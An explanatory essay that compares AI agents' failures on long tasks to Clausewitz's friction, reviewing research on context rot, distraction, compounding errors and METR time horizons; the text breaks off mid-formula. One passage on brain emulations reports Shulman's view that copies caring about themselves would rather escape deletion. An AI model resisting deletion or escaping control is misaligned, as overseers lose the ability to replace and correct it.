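# Machine analogues of fatigue, confusion and misread orders in AI agents

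## Friction, the case for copies, and how a language-model agent works

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads a situation, calls a tool such as a browser or a command line, reads the result, and repeats this until it has finished the job. Companies now give agents jobs that run for hours, and on these jobs agents fail in ways that resemble human error. Their work gets worse as the text they have to process grows, and early mistakes carry into later steps. They lose track of instructions given at the start of the job, or respond to the same vague order differently from one day to the next.

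People tire, get confused and misread orders, and armies in particular achieve less in the field than their numbers and equipment would suggest. Some writers on AI had expected a workforce of identical digital copies to avoid most of this loss. But AI agents have failings too, and the questions are whether engineers can remove them and how far they are the human failings in another form.

### Friction

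An army's losses of this kind are usually called friction. Carl von Clausewitz gave the idea a short chapter (Book I, chapter 7) in *On War*, the unfinished treatise he worked on in the 1820s. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote, and he illustrated the difficulty with a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of his journey easily in an evening, four or five leagues on a good road with post-horses. At the last station but one he finds no horses, or bad ones. Then come hills, a poor road and a dark night, and in the end he is glad to reach the next station and its miserable lodging. In war, too, small, ordinary obstacles that nobody could write into a plan add up until the army falls short of it.

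Some of this friction comes from the soldiers. Clausewitz says an army looks like a simple machine but consists of individuals who each bring their own friction. Even the least important soldier in a battalion can by chance cause delay and even disorder, although in theory discipline holds the battalion together and a commander of proven zeal is responsible for carrying out the order. Danger and physical exertion make this far worse.

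The rest of the friction comes from things outside the army, such as the weather. Fog can keep soldiers from seeing the enemy, a battery from firing at the right moment and a report from reaching the general. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one and leave the cavalry stuck in mud. Flawless soldiers would still face fog and rain, which weakens any argument that better soldiers would abolish friction. Clausewitz thought a strong will could overcome friction, though the effort would also wear out the army. He wanted generals to understand friction so that they would not expect precision it makes impossible.

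In his next chapter, *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, he groups danger, bodily effort, information and friction under the name of a general friction. Danger has no obvious counterpart in a language model, but fatigue, confusion and misread orders, which fall under the other three, do seem to have counterparts. Fatigue is the loss of ability that comes from the effort itself. Confusion is a wrong or incomplete picture of the situation, caused by missing reports or by too many of them. A misread order is one that arrives but produces an action its sender did not intend, like the order at Balaclava in 1854 that sent British cavalry against the wrong guns.

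### The argument for copies

The claim that digital workers would escape these failings took shape around brain emulation, a technology that does not exist. It would scan a human brain and run it as software. An emulation would tire, because it would behave as the original person does, but its owner could save its state at intervals. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes how the owner could find the saved state in which the emulation worked best, start a copy from it whenever a short job comes up, delete the copy when the job ends, and give the hardware to a new copy at its peak. People's output varies so much with fatigue, distraction and boredom that Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity several times over for jobs that take under an hour or so. For a longer job, the emulation would first learn whatever the job requires, and the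 owner would then take a new snapshot and cut the remaining work into short pieces.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, repeats the proposal and adds that one might edit the neural effects of fatigue out of an emulation, or build an AI from scratch that never had boredom. The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, makes disposable copies the ordinary form of labour. These copies, which he calls spurs, begin at the start of a workday and end or retire by its close. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from the task. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 18*, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes the same practice, since emulations would be so cheap to copy that it would often be convenient to make one and switch it off later.

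Besides fatigue, Clausewitz's battalion has the problem that its members differ, and copying seems to deal with this too. Shulman imagines a government that tests one saved mind exhaustively, in staged situations and by inspecting its software directly, until it is sure of that mind's loyalties. The government could then staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with billions of copies, replacing each one after a short period so that its opinions don't drift. Bostrom's version, as summarized in the guide *Superintelligence 5*, is that duplicated minds could have well-aligned goals because they are duplicates, and that some kinds of AI could share memories.

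The boldest claim about misread orders comes from the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, which Marginal Revolution excerpted admiringly in *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025). Patel imagines a company in which copies of an AI chief executive replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code and answer every customer. The central AI keeps sending out specialised copies of itself and absorbing what they learn. He concludes that there would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", because the copies would pass their internal numerical representations directly to each other instead of writing memos, much as one layer of a neural network passes its output to the next.

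Dwarkesh gives the picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right, and it concerns future systems that can do nearly anything a person can, so the behaviour of present agents cannot refute it. One of his footnotes does weaken it. He writes that future AIs might prefer to keep communicating in discrete tokens, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress information into insight. That may well be true, but a compressed message leaves things out, and the receiver has to guess at them. Present agents mostly brief each other in ordinary text, so they already have this narrow channel.

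Hanson's copies begin with exactly the same memories and habits but diverge from then on, and he expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly. Shulman's remedy for divergence is to delete copies after a limited time, which requires copies that consent to it, and he expects that emulations who care mainly about themselves would rather escape. Sotala lists perfect co-operation among the advantages of digital minds in general, but concedes that emulated people might co-operate no better than living ones do. Copies therefore become less alike with use, and the owner can make them identical again only by discarding what they have learned since the snapshot. That loss is acceptable for a one-hour job, but on a campaign or a month-long software project, most of what a worker needs to know is what has happened since the start.

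### How an agent works

A language model satisfies the condition about copies in its strictest form, though it involves no scanned brain. It is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are set in training and ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. Its input is a sequence of tokens, units of text that average a little shorter than a word. Its output is a probability for every token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again, until the reply is complete. In symbols, the reply *y* is a random draw from a distribution p_θ(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the input and θ is the weights.

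Running the function doesn't change θ. Nothing carries over from one call to the next, so the model can use only what it learned in training and the text of the current input. Chatbot users seldom notice this, because the chat program sends the earlier conversation with each new message. Products that advertise a memory generally save notes and insert them into later inputs. The input has a maximum length, called the context window, which in leading models ranges from a few hundred thousand tokens to a million or more.

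Besides the model, an agent needs a harness, which is ordinary software that feeds the model its text, runs its tool calls and manages its history. The harness begins with a text *h*₀ that contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's order. At each step *t* the model produces an action *a*ₜ, drawn from p_θ(*a* | *h*ₜ₋₁). The harness carries out the action, gets a result *r*ₜ, and appends both, so that *h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ + *a*ₜ + *r*ₜ. Then it calls the model again with the longer text. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer instead of a tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps or money.

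Suppose an office manager tells an agent to buy enough printer paper to last until the end of the month and to spend no more than £200. The token counts in this example are invented but realistic.

1. The harness sends 3,000 tokens: instructions, tool descriptions and the order. The model replies with a request to open the stock spreadsheet, and the harness opens it.
2. The input is now 5,000 tokens, because it includes the spreadsheet. From the weekly usage figures the model works out that the office needs eight more boxes, and it requests a search of the supplier's catalogue.
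3. The catalogue page brings the input to 11,000 tokens, most of them about staplers and ink. The model finds paper at £24 a box, checks that eight boxes cost £192, and requests the purchase.
4. The supplier's site returns an error: the delivery address is missing. At 11,200 tokens, the model asks for the file of office addresses.
5. With the address in an input of 12,000 tokens, the model submits the purchase again.
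6. A confirmation comes back. The model reads 12,400 tokens and, with no further tool call, writes the manager a two-line report.

The spending limit appears once, near the top of the text. It still affects the purchase at step 5 because the harness sends those opening lines again at every step. If the harness had dropped them to save space, the model at step 5 would have had the limit only if its own earlier remarks mentioned it. If the model had misread the weekly usage at step 2, the wrong figure would also have stayed in the text and looked like any other established fact at every later step.

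The repetition also adds computation. The final text was 12,400 tokens long, but the six calls together processed 54,600, because each one went through everything before it. If a job starts with *h*₀ tokens and every step adds *s*, then *n* calls process about *n·h*₀ + *s·n*(*n*−1)/2 tokens, which grows with the square of the job's length. Providers reduce this computation by storing the intermediate results for text that has not changed. The paper-buying agent added about 1,900 tokens a step, so it would fill a million-token window after about 530 steps. Well before then, most harnesses start to cut or summarise the older history, which engineers call compaction.

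### What a copy shares with its original

If the office runs ten copies of this agent, copying guarantees only that all ten have the same θ. The formula's other terms, the input *x* and the random draw, can differ between copies.

Copies of an agent can make a mistake together when their inputs lack a fact. Suppose two managers give two copies the same order a minute apart. Both copies open the stock sheet before either purchase shows up in it, both correctly conclude that the office needs eight boxes, and the office ends up with sixteen boxes and a bill of £384. Neither copy's input included the other's purchase, much as Clausewitz's fog kept reports from the general. A careful designer would have the copies message each other, but messages take time and connections fail. The CAP theorem, a result about distributed databases, describes this limit precisely for shared records. When the link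 between two machines goes down, they must either stop answering some requests until it returns or risk answering from records that disagree. A commander who wants units to keep moving under jamming has to accept that disagreement, however similar the units are. Machines can coordinate much faster and more accurately than people, but not perfectly and instantly.

The copies then diverge further as their histories accumulate. After a hundred steps, each one is working from its own long document of search results, errors and half-finished plans. With language models, the divergence Hanson described takes minutes.

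The random draw can make copies act differently even when their inputs are identical. If the model gives one reading of a slightly ambiguous order a 90% probability and the other 10%, the chance that ten copies all choose the likelier reading is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An operator can set the software always to take the most probable token, which removes most of the variation, although small numerical differences between computing runs may still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. In a battalion, a soldier who misunderstands an order often has a neighbour who understood it, but ten copies that all take the likeliest reading will all make the same mistake if that reading is wrong. Asking one copy to check another will therefore catch fewer mistakes than a second opinion from a different person would.

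Use does not fatigue a model's weights, and the thousandth call runs on the same numbers as the first. Each call is much like one of Hanson's spurs, since it starts from the saved state and ends when it has produced its reply. Shulman's scheme deletes the copy's experience along with the copy, whereas the harness writes the experience to a file and gives it to the next call as text. Every step of a long job therefore goes to a model in its original condition that has to read the entire file before it acts, and by the five-hundredth step the file may be as long as several novels.

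## Long inputs and irrelevant text

On a long job, only a small part of the history that an agent's model reads before each action is relevant to that action. The rest costs money to process and also hurts performance, because models do not use every part of a long input equally well. Performance falls as the input grows, even when the input still fits in the context window. Engineers call this context rot.

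Researchers can't cleanly measure the effect of long inputs from logs of real jobs, because the longest jobs also tend to be the hardest. They therefore keep the question the same and change only the text around it.

### Where the answer stands in the text

Most later work starts from an experiment in *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer in a Wikipedia paragraph. They gave the model each question along with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens. One passage contained the answer, and a search program had picked the others because they looked relevant but did not contain it. The researchers varied the position of the passage with the answer and counted the replies that included a correct answer.

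Models did best when the passage containing the answer came first or last and worst when it was somewhere in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages, using what it had learned in training, and 88.3% when given only the passage with the answer. Moving that passage within a longer list could cut its accuracy by more than 20%. With 20 or 30 passages, the worst positions brought its accuracy below 56.1%, so it would have done better with no passages.

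Thirty such passages come to about 3,000 tokens, a very small input for the models of 2026. At the time, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with four times the context window did no better, producing an almost identical curve on the same inputs.

Liu and colleagues then tested simple lookup by giving models 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and asking for the partner of one of them. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length, but the larger-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at the worst position in the longest list. The GPT model reached 100% when the researchers put the question before the list as well as after it. In models of this type, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so when the question comes only at the end, the model processes every pair without any information about which one it will need. Repeating the question hardly helped with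 the Wikipedia questions, where the model also has to work out which of several similar passages is the right one.

The curve resembles the serial-position effect in human memory: people tend to remember the first and last items of a list best. Liu and colleagues found the likeness surprising, since a language model can technically reach any token in its input equally well. The curve has not proved very stable. In *HELMET* (2024), a broader test of long-context models, researchers hid a fact at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The models generally did best with the most recent text, and in long inputs they often found a fact in the middle more reliably than one at the start. This pattern is more worrying than the curve for an agent, because its orders come at the start of the input.

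*Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from the retrieval software company Chroma, tests 11 positions for the relevant text and reports no notable difference in performance between them. Worse performance when that text is in the middle of the input seems specific to particular models and tasks, while the decline as inputs get longer is much more widespread.

### Length when the wording differs

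In the usual test of long inputs, a model must answer a question about one sentence, the needle, hidden in a long document, the haystack. By 2025 leading models scored almost perfectly, but the question usually repeats words from the needle, so a model can succeed by matching them.

NoLiMa, short for "No Literal Matching", is a benchmark from Modarressi and colleagues (2025) that removes most of this overlap. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), which uses the benchmark, the haystack contains the sentence "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to connect the opera house with the city before it can find the sentence. According to Chroma, 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs need such outside knowledge, so a low score may come from missing knowledge as well as from poor search. The drop in score between short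 and long inputs is more informative than the score itself, because the knowledge needed stays the same.

Accuracy can fall steeply as inputs get longer. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on NoLiMa with inputs of 4,000 tokens, 32.9% with 8,000, 27.2% with 16,000 and 17.2% with 32,000. The smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0% over the same range. On an easier question-answering task, Qwen2.5-7B fell less, from 86.4% at 4,000 tokens to 71.4% at 64,000. Both models are small, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a leading model would do, but they show how much the effect of length depends on the task.

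Chroma's researchers studied this dependence across 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. According to the project page, also titled *Context Rot*, the work began when one of the researchers was reading logs of an agent repairing software. The agent's choices made less sense as it went on, and it repeated mistakes and lost track of critical earlier information.

For its controlled tests, Chroma used a fixed question, such as "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and wrote eight answers, or needles, whose wording varied in how closely it matched the question's. It hid each needle in essays or scientific papers at eight lengths, up to the maximum each model accepts. At short lengths, the better models found even the needles with distant wording. As the text got longer, accuracy fell, and it fell faster for needles less similar to the question.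 The question and needle were the same at every length, so their difficulty cannot explain the decline. Chroma plots the decline for each model but gives no overall figure.

Another of its tests is closer to an agent's situation. The researchers asked 306 questions about a user's past chats twice each, once with the full chat history (about 113,000 tokens on average) and once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did markedly better with the shorter input. Letting the models reason at length before answering raised both scores, but a gap remained. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 had to work out how many days separated a gardening workshop from the planting of some tomato saplings, and it wrongly replied that the chat history did not give the dates.

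Researchers asked models to copy texts of 25 to 10,000 words, each made up of one repeated word with a single different word somewhere in it. A short computer program can do this perfectly at any length, but every model's copies got worse as the text grew. Some models stopped too early, and others repeated the word until they hit their output limit. With texts of around 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote that it needed to take a break and might go to the beach.

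That output almost certainly isn't fatigue, though it reads like it, because using the model doesn't change its weights. The model learned from text by people, who complain about tasks this dull, so once it stopped copying correctly, a complaint was one of the more likely continuations.

Chroma has a commercial interest in these findings, since its software picks out a few relevant passages so that a model need not process everything. It has published the code so that others can rerun the tests. The result least useful for selling that software is that all 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order. The researchers had expected a stray fact to stand out more in a coherent essay, and they offer no explanation for the result.

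### Proposed causes, and which of them researchers have tested

The most common explanation concerns attention, the operation by which a language model brings information from earlier tokens into the one it is processing. The model gives each earlier token *i* a score *s*ᵢ for how well it matches what the model needs at that point. It then converts the scores into weights:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

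Attention weights always add up to 1, so every additional token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one relevant token scores 8 higher than *n* irrelevant tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is then e⁸/(e⁸ + *n*), which is 75% with 1,000 irrelevant tokens and 3% with 100,000. To keep the weight at 75% in the longer input, the model would need a score gap of 12.6.

This simple picture would also account for the effect of wording. A needle only loosely related in meaning to the question gets a lower score than one that repeats the question's words, so it disappears sooner as *n* grows. But a real model performs many attention operations, in parallel and in successive layers, and training can sharpen the scores. The formula therefore shows how dilution could happen without showing that it causes the measured falls. Chroma's researchers say they have not explained the mechanism.

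It is not settled whether models fail to find the right passage or find it and then use it badly. The title of *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) suggests that they use it badly, while the title of *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) suggests that they fail to find it. The 2026 paper adapts NoLiMa to inputs of up to a million characters and requires the model to cite the sentence its answer is based on, so that a correct guess from general knowledge is not mistaken for reading. Both papers may be right about their own tasks.

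The way a model represents the order of its tokens is another possible cause of errors on long inputs. Many current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates the numbers that represent each token by an angle that depends on its place in the text. Researchers can test the effect of RoPE by changing it in a trained model. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* reports that adjusting RoPE according to the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. The altered model still lost about half its accuracy between the two lengths, as the original had. The treatment of position therefore seems to cause many errors at both lengths but rather little of the decline between them.

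The explanation with the best experimental support is that models train mostly on short texts, because long ones are scarce and take more computation. MPT-30B, one of the open models in the 2023 study, trained on a trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048 and then on only 50 billion in sequences of 8,192. Liu and colleagues also tested Flan-UL2, which trained on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. Within that length, its best and worst positions differed by only 1.9 percentage points, and the weakness in the middle appeared on longer inputs. Flan-UL2 also has a different architecture from the other models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training length. Liu and colleagues also found that the weakness doesn't originate in the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. MPT-30B had it before that stage, with a gap of nearly 10 points between best and worst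 positions, and the stage narrowed the gap to about 4.

In *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024), researchers trained the open model Mistral-7B further on artificial questions about inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Some answers depended on a single stretch of about 128 tokens, others on combining several stretches. This largely removed the model's weakness at using information in the middle of the input. The study covered one small model and only the effect of position, but it tested the suspected cause directly by changing the training.

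If training is a large part of the cause, better training should reduce context rot. The *Context Rot* project page has a caveat that its results describe the models of July 2025, and that more training may well make later models more consistent. Developers have since replaced every model in that test, so its curves don't show how a leading model of late 2026 performs. AI companies were still taking the problem seriously after the report came out. The page lists Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's material on sub-agents for its Codex coding tool among the places that have featured the work.

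### Distraction in short inputs

Even in a short input, one irrelevant line can cause a model to make mistakes. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to grade-school arithmetic problems. Accuracy fell sharply, even with the best prompting methods of the time. It improved when the model solved each problem several times and kept the most frequent answer, or when the prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant information.

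GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark from researchers at Apple, included a harder variant called "no-op", a programmer's term for an operation that does nothing. Its problems contain an extra clause that looks relevant to the calculation but doesn't change the answer. One might read: "A baker makes 48 rolls on Monday and 36 on Tuesday. On Wednesday she makes twice as many as on Monday, but seven of them are slightly smaller than the rest. How many rolls has she made?"

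Wednesday's batch is 96 rolls, so the total is 48 + 36 + 96 = 180. The seven small rolls still count, but a distracted solver subtracts them and gets 173. The mistake is easy to make because almost every number in a school problem has a use, and "but seven of them" normally signals a subtraction. Language models have seen a great many school problems, and a solver who has learned the habits of such problems will subtract without checking whether it makes sense.

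Irrelevant text still distracted newer models in 2025. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated arithmetic problems from diagrams of quantities and their relations, which let them control exactly how much irrelevant material they added. This material led models to choose wrong steps and make more arithmetic mistakes. Training on problems with strong distractors improved performance, including on kinds of problem the models had not trained on, just as training had reduced the effect of position.

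Off-topic text can help a model as well as harm it. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), researchers put various sentences in front of simple factual prompts and measured how strongly Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, favoured the correct next word. Irrelevant sentences and random tokens slightly lowered the correct answer's score, but a sentence on a related topic could raise it. For example, the model's top continuations for a prompt about the language people speak in Argentina included "love" and "football", but adding a sentence about Russia's main language before the prompt moved them towards Spanish.

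Irrelevant text lowers accuracy most when it nearly answers the question. Chroma tested this with a question about a classmate's writing advice. The correct passage, called the needle, recommended writing every week. The researchers added distractors, which were sentences about a college professor's advice, the classmate's worst advice, a high school classmate's advice, and advice the writer no longer believed in. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with the length of the input. In the attention formula, a distractor with the same score as the needle gets the same weight, however short the text. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while OpenAI's GPT models most often gave a confident wrong answer.

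An agent's history fills up with this sort of text, such as the old version of a file beside the new one, last week's price beside today's, search results for someone with a similar name, and the agent's own earlier mistakes.

### Agents that stop searching too soon

All these effects occur together in agents that search the web for a long time. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, examined four large open-weight models: GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and MiniMax-M2.5. They left out closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 because they needed to read the models' reasoning, which companies usually encrypt. Their results are the best evidence on 2026 models doing a real task, but are only suggestive for the strongest models.

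Each agent had up to 100 turns to query a search engine, open pages and submit an answer. The questions came from three benchmarks. BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch use the live web, and BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents. A typical BrowseComp question uses indirect clues to ask for something obscure, such as the serial number of an aircraft whose type had a top speed above 1,000 kilometres an hour and set an intercontinental record. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

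Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, sorted the runs by how they ended, using the agent's answer and its last reasoning before that answer. The agent either gave up, answered while expressing unresolved doubt in its reasoning, answered with confidence, or reached a limit without answering. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human experts on 98.7% of 300 sample runs.

On BrowseComp, GLM-4.7 answered correctly in 33.8% of runs, gave up in 38.6%, ended with a doubtful wrong answer in 19.6%, and gave a confident wrong answer in 8.0%. The stronger GLM-5.0 answered correctly in 44.6% of runs and gave up or ended with a doubtful wrong answer in another 44.8%. Xia and colleagues classify both giving up and doubtful wrong answers as inconclusive search failures. No BrowseComp run by any of the four models hit a limit. According to the first version of the paper, from 2 June 2026, GLM-4.7's runs averaged 67,100 tokens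 in a window of about 200,000, and Qwen3.5's averaged 57,800 in a window of 256,000.

One such run ended with one of the doubtful answers. The agent had to name the 2005 governor of the state that has the lowest population density in its country, shares its state bird with another state, and has a border of more than 800 kilometres with a neighbouring state. It assumed the country was the United States and arrived at Alaska. It noted in its reasoning that Alaska shares neither its bird nor a border with any other state, but then suggested that the question might contain errors and submitted Alaska's governor. The correct answer was the governor of an Indian state.

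Accuracy dropped sharply in the longer runs, and these two kinds of failure became the most common. Length may not be the cause, because hard questions produce long runs and would produce failures at any length. To account for this, the researchers rated each question by how often the same model solved it in five attempts. Inconclusive endings were common even among the failures on questions the model usually got right. The researchers also had a model mark each step where a run was struggling, meaning that it failed repeatedly or made no progress. Runs were generally more likely to end inconclusively if they had more struggling steps than others of similar length, or if they were longer than others with a similar share of struggling steps.

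The third answer is an experiment that appears in the June version but not in the revised one. Xia and colleagues deleted parts of the accumulated text while an agent was working, always keeping the latest three turns. When they deleted everything older, inconclusive endings almost vanished, but many more runs went unfinished. When they deleted only the agent's earlier reasoning, runs got longer, with Qwen3.5's average rising from 57,800 to 71,700 tokens, but fewer ended inconclusively. This suggests that the content of the text matters as well as its length, and a record of failed attempts seems to make another failure more likely.

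An agent that stops searching looks much like a discouraged person, but encouragement made almost no difference. When the researchers told agents that had stopped to keep searching, up to twice per run, GLM-4.7's rate of inconclusive endings on BrowseComp went from 58.2% to 57.8%. Deleting text from the input works immediately, though removing a tired soldier's papers would not cure his fatigue. In Clausewitz's terms, the trouble is closer to confusion from too many reports than to fatigue.

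### What the remedies buy

Xia and colleagues compared seven ways to keep an agent's input short. Three replace the older history with a summary, and differ in whether the trigger is the length of the input, the number of turns or signs of struggle. Three others delete old search results, one of them with a summary added when the input still gets too long. The last, FoldAgent, lets the main agent pass parts of the search to sub-agents, which work in inputs of their own and return only a short result. For Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, they report these figures:

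| Method | Correct (%) | Tool calls per run | Inconclusive (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0 | 21.7 | 53.4 | 0.0 |
| Summary, by length | 46.6 | 57.7 | 2.4 | 38.0 |
| Summary, by turns | 46.6 | 53.7 | 1.8 | 38.4 |
| Summary, by signs of struggle | 45.8 | 53.4 | 4.6 | 37.0 |
| Delete all tool results but the last | 44.6 | 40.8 | 19.4 | 17.0 |
| Keep the latest three turns in full | 43.8 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 4.2 |
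| Keep the latest three turns, plus summary | 48.2 | 46.8 | 16.2 | 17.6 |
| Sub-agents | 54.0 | 57.4 | 6.4 | 30.4 |

Every method raised accuracy and roughly doubled the number of tool calls or more. Summaries almost eliminated inconclusive endings, but most of those runs instead reached the limit of 100 turns without an answer. The agents kept searching, which sometimes helped, so the researchers describe the remedies as a way of using more computation on a question. The timing of the summary makes little difference to accuracy. With a trigger at 32,000 tokens, 2.4% of runs ended inconclusively, 38.0% ended without an answer, and accuracy was 46.6%. With a trigger at 64,000 tokens, the figures were 20.2%, 16.0% and 45.0%. The difference in accuracy is within the variation between repeated runs. Summaries can also lose information the agent needs.

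The best method depends on the model. Sub-agents raised Qwen3.5's average score across the three benchmarks from 54.4% to 64.9%, the best result of any method. For GLM-4.7, the weaker agent, sub-agents ranked last of the seven methods at 57.5%, though this was still above the 51.8% it scored with its full history. An agent has to decide when to call a sub-agent and what to ask it to do, and a weaker model probably does that badly.

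The researchers also tried leaving each agent's history unchanged and running it eight times on every question. They discarded runs that ended with the agent giving up or expressing doubt, then took a majority vote among the rest. Compared with a vote over all eight runs, this raised Qwen3.5's average accuracy from 64.9% to 69.4% and GLM-4.7's from 64.0% to 66.6%. The filter works because a model's expressed doubt helps predict whether its answer is wrong. On BrowseComp, 78% of Qwen3.5's confident answers were right, compared with only 69% on xbench-DeepSearch. Confident wrong answers made up between 23% and 27% of all xbench-DeepSearch runs for each of the four models, and a filter based on doubt cannot remove them.

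## How errors accumulate over a long task

Xia and colleagues' search agents mostly failed at the end of a run, when they gave up or submitted an answer they doubted. When the steps of a job depend on each other, an agent can also make a mistake early and then build on it. Longer jobs give an agent more chances to go wrong, so they fail more often even if the agent's accuracy doesn't drop along the way.

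### The compounding formula

Let *e* be the per-step error rate, the probability that an agent makes a mistake at any one step, and let *n* be the number of steps. The agent gets through the first step with probability 1 − *e*, through the first two with probability (1 − *e*)², and through the whole job with probability

P(success) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step finishes a 100-step job without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%.

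| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

For small *e* the formula is close to exp(−*en*), so only the product of error rate and length matters. Cutting an agent's error rate to a tenth lets it do jobs ten times as long with about the same chance of success.

The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects one. The first assumption matters least. Diagnosing a fault is riskier than opening a file, but when all the error rates are small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on their sum.

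If an agent errs at a share *e* of its steps, and notices and fixes a share *c* of those errors before they do harm, its effective error rate is *e*(1 − *c*). An agent that errs at 1% of steps and repairs nine errors in ten therefore does as well on a 100-step job as one that errs at 0.1% of steps and repairs nothing.

At the same average error rate, an agent can be more likely to finish a long task without a mistake if its errors cluster. Suppose 1% of steps are wrong. If errors are independent, the agent gets through 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time. If each misunderstanding instead spoils ten steps in a row, a new run of errors starts at only about one step in a thousand, and the figure rises to about 90%. Errors caused by an earlier error lower the success rate only in jobs that the agent would otherwise have rescued.

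### A half-life for agents

The most widely used data on long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs agents on the same tasks several times each, and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. These horizons have doubled every few months.

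The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the compounding formula with human minutes in place of steps. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

and *T* works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the 80% horizon, set S(*t*) to 0.8, which gives *t* = *T* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.322 *T*. The best agent in METR's data at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR had measured 15, which Ord considered within the noise.

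He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second inference is weaker, because an agent that repaired a fixed share of its errors would also fail at a constant rate.

The half-life model fits Claude Opus 4.5 badly. On METR's original task suite, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The half-life model predicts that the 80% horizon will be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes here, but the measured ratio is 0.09.

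Some of that gap may be noise. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the original suite. At the bottom of that range, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from 27. On METR's larger suite, the 50% estimate is 320 minutes, but people had timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. In a post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) says the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

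The method of fitting the curve also matters. METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions that its curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few silly failures there flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve has a longer 50% horizon and a shorter 80% one. METR tested this on the later Claude Opus 4.6 by changing its results to show success on every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made every curve a little too flat. The figures of 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes predate that correction.

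Tasks of unequal difficulty can produce the gap even with perfect measurement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%, and that its failure rate is constant on each. Success across all the tasks is

S(*t*) = 0.6 × 2^(−*t*/1080) + 0.4 × 2^(−*t*/30)

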